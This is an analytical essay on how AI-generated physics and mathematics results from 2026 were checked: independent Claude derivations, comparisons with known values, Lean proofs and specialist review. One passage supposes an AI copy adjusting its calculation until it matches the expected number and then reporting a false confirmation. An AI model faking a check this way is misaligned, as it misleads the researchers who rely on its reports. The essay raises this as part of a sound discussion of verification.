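The obvious candidate is pure Yang–Mills theory on a small sphere, for which *A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* worked out the three-loop terms in 2005. It is unclear whether the physicist used it, but leaving it out would be odd. Running it would mean removing the scalars and fermions from the program and moving to the temperature where gluons alone make the cold phase unstable. There x = 2 − √3, or about 0.268, compared with 0.072 in the N = 4 theory. Each extra unit of energy then makes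 the contribution only about 4 times smaller, rather than 14 times, so the program needs more energy levels for the same accuracy. This makes the old problem a good test of the numerical work.

The check against pure Yang–Mills theory cannot test the part of the calculation that was new in 2026. A program that handles gluons correctly could give one type of fermion diagram the wrong sign and still produce the correct result for pure Yang–Mills theory.

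Comparison with another known number, the Hagedorn temperature T_H of the N = 4 theory, would cover most of that gap. The three-loop diagrams that contribute to b have two regions with winding +1 and two with winding −1. The same diagrams also have a part in which one region has winding +1, one has winding −1 and the other two have winding 0. That part shifts T_H by an amount proportional to λ². Physicists already know T_H from the quantum spectral curve, a method that uses no thermal diagrams. The comparison would therefore test every kind of three-loop diagram, including those with scalars and fermions.

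| Known result | What it would test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| T_H with no interactions | The list of particles and their energies | Mistakes in any interaction |
| Shift of T_H proportional to λ | Two-loop diagrams and the definition of λ | Mistakes at three loops |
| b for pure Yang–Mills theory | Three-loop gluon diagrams and the cutoff | Mistakes with scalars or fermions |
| Shift of T_H proportional to λ² | Three-loop diagrams with every kind of field | Mistakes in picking out the windings that matter for b |

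"Several known cases" could mean demanding tests or easy ones. Three comparisons at zero coupling would barely test b, because b is zero there. Agreement with both of the last two rows of the table would make a mistake very unlikely.

### How independent two Claude calculations can be

EconoTimes gave b to three figures and described the two Claude results as the same. If they agree to all three figures, coincidence is very unlikely, because two unrelated wrong answers would match that closely perhaps once in a thousand times. The bigger risk is that both calculations contain the same mistake.

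Suppose, for illustration, that each calculation has a one in five chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, two matching answers will be wrong only about once in 16,000 cases. But if a tenth of the mistakes are ones that both calculations would make, such as a misremembered formula, matching answers will be wrong about 3% of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared mistakes, so adding a third copy that makes the same ones would not help.

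Copies of Claude tend to misremember the same things, and they may also start from the same papers. If the formula in the 2003 study contains a misprint, every copy that takes the formula from there will repeat the error, however carefully it works afterwards. A different method protects against these mistakes only to the extent that it doesn't rely on the same memories or papers.

Some methods that count as different share many of the same steps. For example, Claude could have repeated the calculation in another gauge, which is a different way of describing the gluon field. That would expose mistakes in the lines for the electric force, and probably in the cutoff. But both versions would use the same list of vibration patterns and mostly the same overlap integrals, so the comparison could miss a mistake in those.

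A count of states in the cold phase would share much less. Averaging over u₁ with the action S shows that, close to T_H, the logarithm of the partition function contains the terms

−ln m₁² − 2b / (N² m₁⁴).

The second term is a small correction that disappears as N grows. In principle, a physicist could calculate it from the energies of the theory's states, without thermal diagrams, and then read off b. The calculation would be hard, but if it gave −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², it would be very difficult to explain the agreement by a shared mistake.

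It also matters whether the second copy of Claude knew the first answer, because adjusting one factor is enough to make a single number match. Nobody could fake the match between the two nine-loop routes that way. Comparing intermediate results would be more convincing. For example, two diagram calculations in different gauges could be compared on the two-loop and three-loop contributions at several temperatures, which would give dozens of numbers to match.

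Shared notes can spread a faked check as easily as a wrong formula. If one copy adjusted its calculation until it got the expected number and then reported a match, every copy that read the report would treat the number as confirmed. A copy that hasn't seen the first calculation can't imitate its shortcuts and doesn't know which number to aim for.

### How reliable the physicist's check is

TheoPhysEval, a test published in October 2026, suggests that physicists' own calculations are wrong more often than one might think. It consists of 50 previously unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the test began when Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. A model may have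 memorised the answer to anything discussed online, so only an unpublished problem can show whether it can do the calculation.

The model's answer was wrong but close, and it succeeded after a few hints (虎嗅网, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, 2026). Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems with clean answers that someone could verify. A typical problem takes a leading specialist about a day. Contributors had to either give up publishing the result elsewhere or do a small research project just for the test. Collecting the problems took about half a year, and the organisers had to make them harder with each new generation of models.

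In September the best models could solve about 60% of the problems without help. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly 90%. The organisers showed it the human solutions to find its errors on the rest. Astra maintained its answers and identified subtle mistakes in several of the human solutions. After the organisers checked again, its score rose to 49 out of 50, according to 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). The one problem it failed resembles a brain-teaser whose solution involves bending the rules slightly.

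A score of nearly 90% is about 44 problems out of 50, so roughly five answers must have changed from wrong to right. If mistakes in the human solutions explain all of these changes, about one human solution in ten was wrong. The experts who wrote these solutions had chosen the problems themselves and knew that others would rely on the answers. They probably checked their work less thoroughly than they would have for a journal, but the physicist who checked Claude's calculation may not have had much time either.

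This makes the choice of known cases important. The value of T_H is a strong standard because several groups have reached it by different routes, so if Claude's program failed to reproduce it, Claude would almost certainly be wrong. An unpublished calculation from somebody's notes is a weaker standard, since a disagreement could come from an error in either calculation.

*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) described the same problem in older tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and graduate researchers at Yale then audited the leading physics tests and regraded the answers. They found that the evaluations were broken and that frontier models were already close to the highest possible scores. Anyone who trusted the published answers would have badly underestimated the models.

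TheoPhysEval makes it somewhat more believable that a language model could calculate b correctly, but the score is for Astra rather than Claude, and the problems are much shorter than this calculation. An agent that gets a day's work right 98% of the time would get through a hundred such days without a mistake only about 13% of the time, unless it caught its mistakes along the way. Sous also found that models working on a research project still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget work they had already established. A long sum with fixed conventions is very sensitive to those faults, so the checks on Claude's calculation matter more than a model's general record on short problems.

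A physicist who reads the derivation can also find things that comparing final answers would not reveal. Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, of La Sapienza University in Rome, were stuck on a mathematical problem about jamming, in which a disordered material suddenly becomes rigid, so they asked Claude to solve it. Claude's proof reportedly contained many errors, but the approach looked promising, and the two physicists developed it into a surprisingly simple solution. Lee (2026) described the case in July in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*. An automatic check would have rejected the proof, but Parisi and Zamponi could see which part was worth keeping because they had spent years on the problem.

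The November calculation's answer could be correct even if the text explaining it is poor. A physicist who only compared numbers would not notice the problem, so reviewers might need to read the explanation too.

### Checks on the bootstrap result

EconoTimes and Reed reported no checks on the modular bootstrap result, but physicists can still compare it with earlier work. If Claude found the exact slope for the spinless bootstrap, it should be close to 1/9.1, the numerical estimate that *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* quotes.

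This comparison would expose only large mistakes. At c = 1,200, slopes of 1/9.05 and 1/9.15 give limits of 132.6 and 131.1. The numerical estimate comes from extrapolating to large c and is probably not precise enough to tell these apart. But if Claude's formula gave 1/9.3, physicists would have to decide whether the formula or the extrapolation was wrong. They could extend the old computer search to larger c and see how the limits changed.

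A better check is available if Claude's paper includes both a functional and a list of energy levels that give the same limit. Together they settle the answer, so readers don't have to trust or repeat Claude's search. The phase-transition problem lacks this advantage, because readers have to redo most of the work to confirm the number.

The functional must never be negative above the gap, but a computer that evaluates it at a million points could still miss a narrow dip below zero between two of them. Interval arithmetic solves this by calculating a range guaranteed to contain all the functional's values over a whole stretch of energies.

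### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check line by line. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. This rules out almost all mistakes in algebra and logic, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read. For example, 凤凰网 reported that a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the machine-checked code runs to about 17 million lines.

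Probably no one formally verified the phase-transition result. 虎嗅网 wrote that OpenAI's Yang–Mills result and Anthropic's black hole results had all been verified with Lean or by independent recalculation, but it did not say which method applied to which result. Only the Yang–Mills proof is known to have been written in Lean, and EconoTimes described recalculation as the check on b. 虎嗅网's statement therefore does not establish whether the bootstrap result has a formal proof.

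Anthropic had the means to produce a formalised proof. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 November, lists the two black hole problems alongside a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The bootstrap result would also suit formalisation, since its central claim is a short statement about which lists of energies can satisfy an equation. Chang and colleagues had already used Lean for a closely related theorem.

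The phase transition is much less suitable for formal proof. Its derivation starts from the rules for diagrams, which physicists trust because they work, but which nobody has fully derived from axioms for a theory like this one. Claude could use Lean to prove that a particular sum of integrals is negative. That would remove any doubt about the arithmetic, but it wouldn't show whether the sum had left out a diagram.

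### The zeta function result

Anthropic's August announcement about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function shows how much checking the company can do and how much it can publish. Anthropic described the checks in the order they happened, starting with Claude's own.

Throughout the search, subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against zeros that mathematicians had already located, and refereed each other's work. When Claude thought it had a new result, it had some subagents review the proof and others look for counterexamples. It downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. It also had subagents prove the result again from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist examine it.

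Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, looked at the paper at short notice. Goldston had co-written some of the work that Claude built on, so he was likely to notice if Claude had misused it. Meanwhile, Claude and another Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, produced a Lean version of the proof. It passed comparator, a standard tool for checking that a Lean file proves the theorem it is supposed to prove.

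These checks make up for each other's weaknesses. Numerical tests can quickly show that a claim is false, but passing them doesn't prove it. Lean can guarantee the logic, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement. The specialists could do that and judge whether the result was new, without having to go through every line, because Lean had already checked the proof.

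| | Phase transition | Modular bootstrap | Nine-loop amplitude | Zeta function bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known results | Several cases | None reported | Used to construct the answer | Thousands of numerical checks |
| Second derivation by Claude | Yes, by another method | None reported | Yes, with over 100,000 matching coefficients | Yes, from scratch |
| Specialists named | None reported | None reported | Lance Dixon | Two at Anthropic and two outside |
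| Formal proof | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes |

The phase-transition result has roughly as much support as a careful physics preprint. Physicists rarely have formal proofs, and many published calculations have never been derived a second time. Its main weakness compared with the zeta function result is the lack of a named specialist who has examined the work and can answer questions about it. Anthropic could easily add the names, which would help other physicists judge how seriously to take the check.

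Anthropic also published detailed transcripts of the zeta function work, along with Claude's explanation of how it reached the result. Transcripts of the phase-transition calculation would let readers check whether the second copy of Claude knew the value of b before it started. That would settle the most important doubt about whether the two methods were independent.

On 13 August Anthropic replaced Claude's zeta function paper with a version that has the same result but a clearer proof and more historical background. A paper can evidently pass a formal check and still be hard for mathematicians to follow, which is a reason to expect revisions to the November preprints too.

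### Responses from outside physicists

No outside physicist seems to have published a detailed assessment of either November calculation so far. Anthropic edited its post on 18 November, a day after publishing it, but there is no sign that the company or anyone else has corrected the results. By contrast, Dixon had independently checked the nine-loop amplitude by the time it was announced, and five physicists reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

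Less than three weeks passed between Anthropic's post and early December, so the silence is weak evidence either way. Specialists who wanted to confirm b would have to repeat a calculation that had stayed unfinished since 2003. They also have much more to read, as 虎嗅网 reported that submissions to arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics had risen by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which they never rose more than 8% a year.

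The zeta function result drew a quicker response. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting mathematical research and not only solve the problems people give it. His comment would fit the phase transition result less well, because physicists had posed that problem and set out the method in advance.

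Some physicists were also arguing about AI and quantum gravity more generally. Three days after Anthropic's post, Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objected to the idea that AI would solve physics next, after mathematics. The objection is compatible with both of Claude's results. A value for b answers one question about an existing theory, but it does not tell physicists which theory of gravity describes the real universe.

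Experts can respond quickly to a bold claim. On 25 November a Stanford physicist posted a separate paper, written with help from GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to have found a quantum theory of gravity. OpenAI's leaders shared it widely. Oppenheim published a rebuttal, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), the next day. The Stanford paper uses canonical quantisation, which starts from Einstein's theory and turns its variables into quantum operators. Oppenheim pointed out that order matters when multiplying quantum operators but not classical variables, so the same starting point can lead to several conflicting theories. The chosen theory also may not reproduce Einstein's at large scales. He thought the paper sidestepped some of the problems that had stalled this approach in the 1980s and assumed away or ignored the others.

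Oppenheim objected to the paper's framework, so he did not need to redo its calculations. His objection would stand even if a second copy of Astra had repeated every step and agreed with the first. Claude's two results are less open to this kind of criticism, because the link between b and the order of the transition has been in the literature since 2003, and the bootstrap limit follows from an equation that every theory of the relevant type must satisfy. If either result is wrong, the mistake is probably in the derivation, where a specialist would need weeks to find it.
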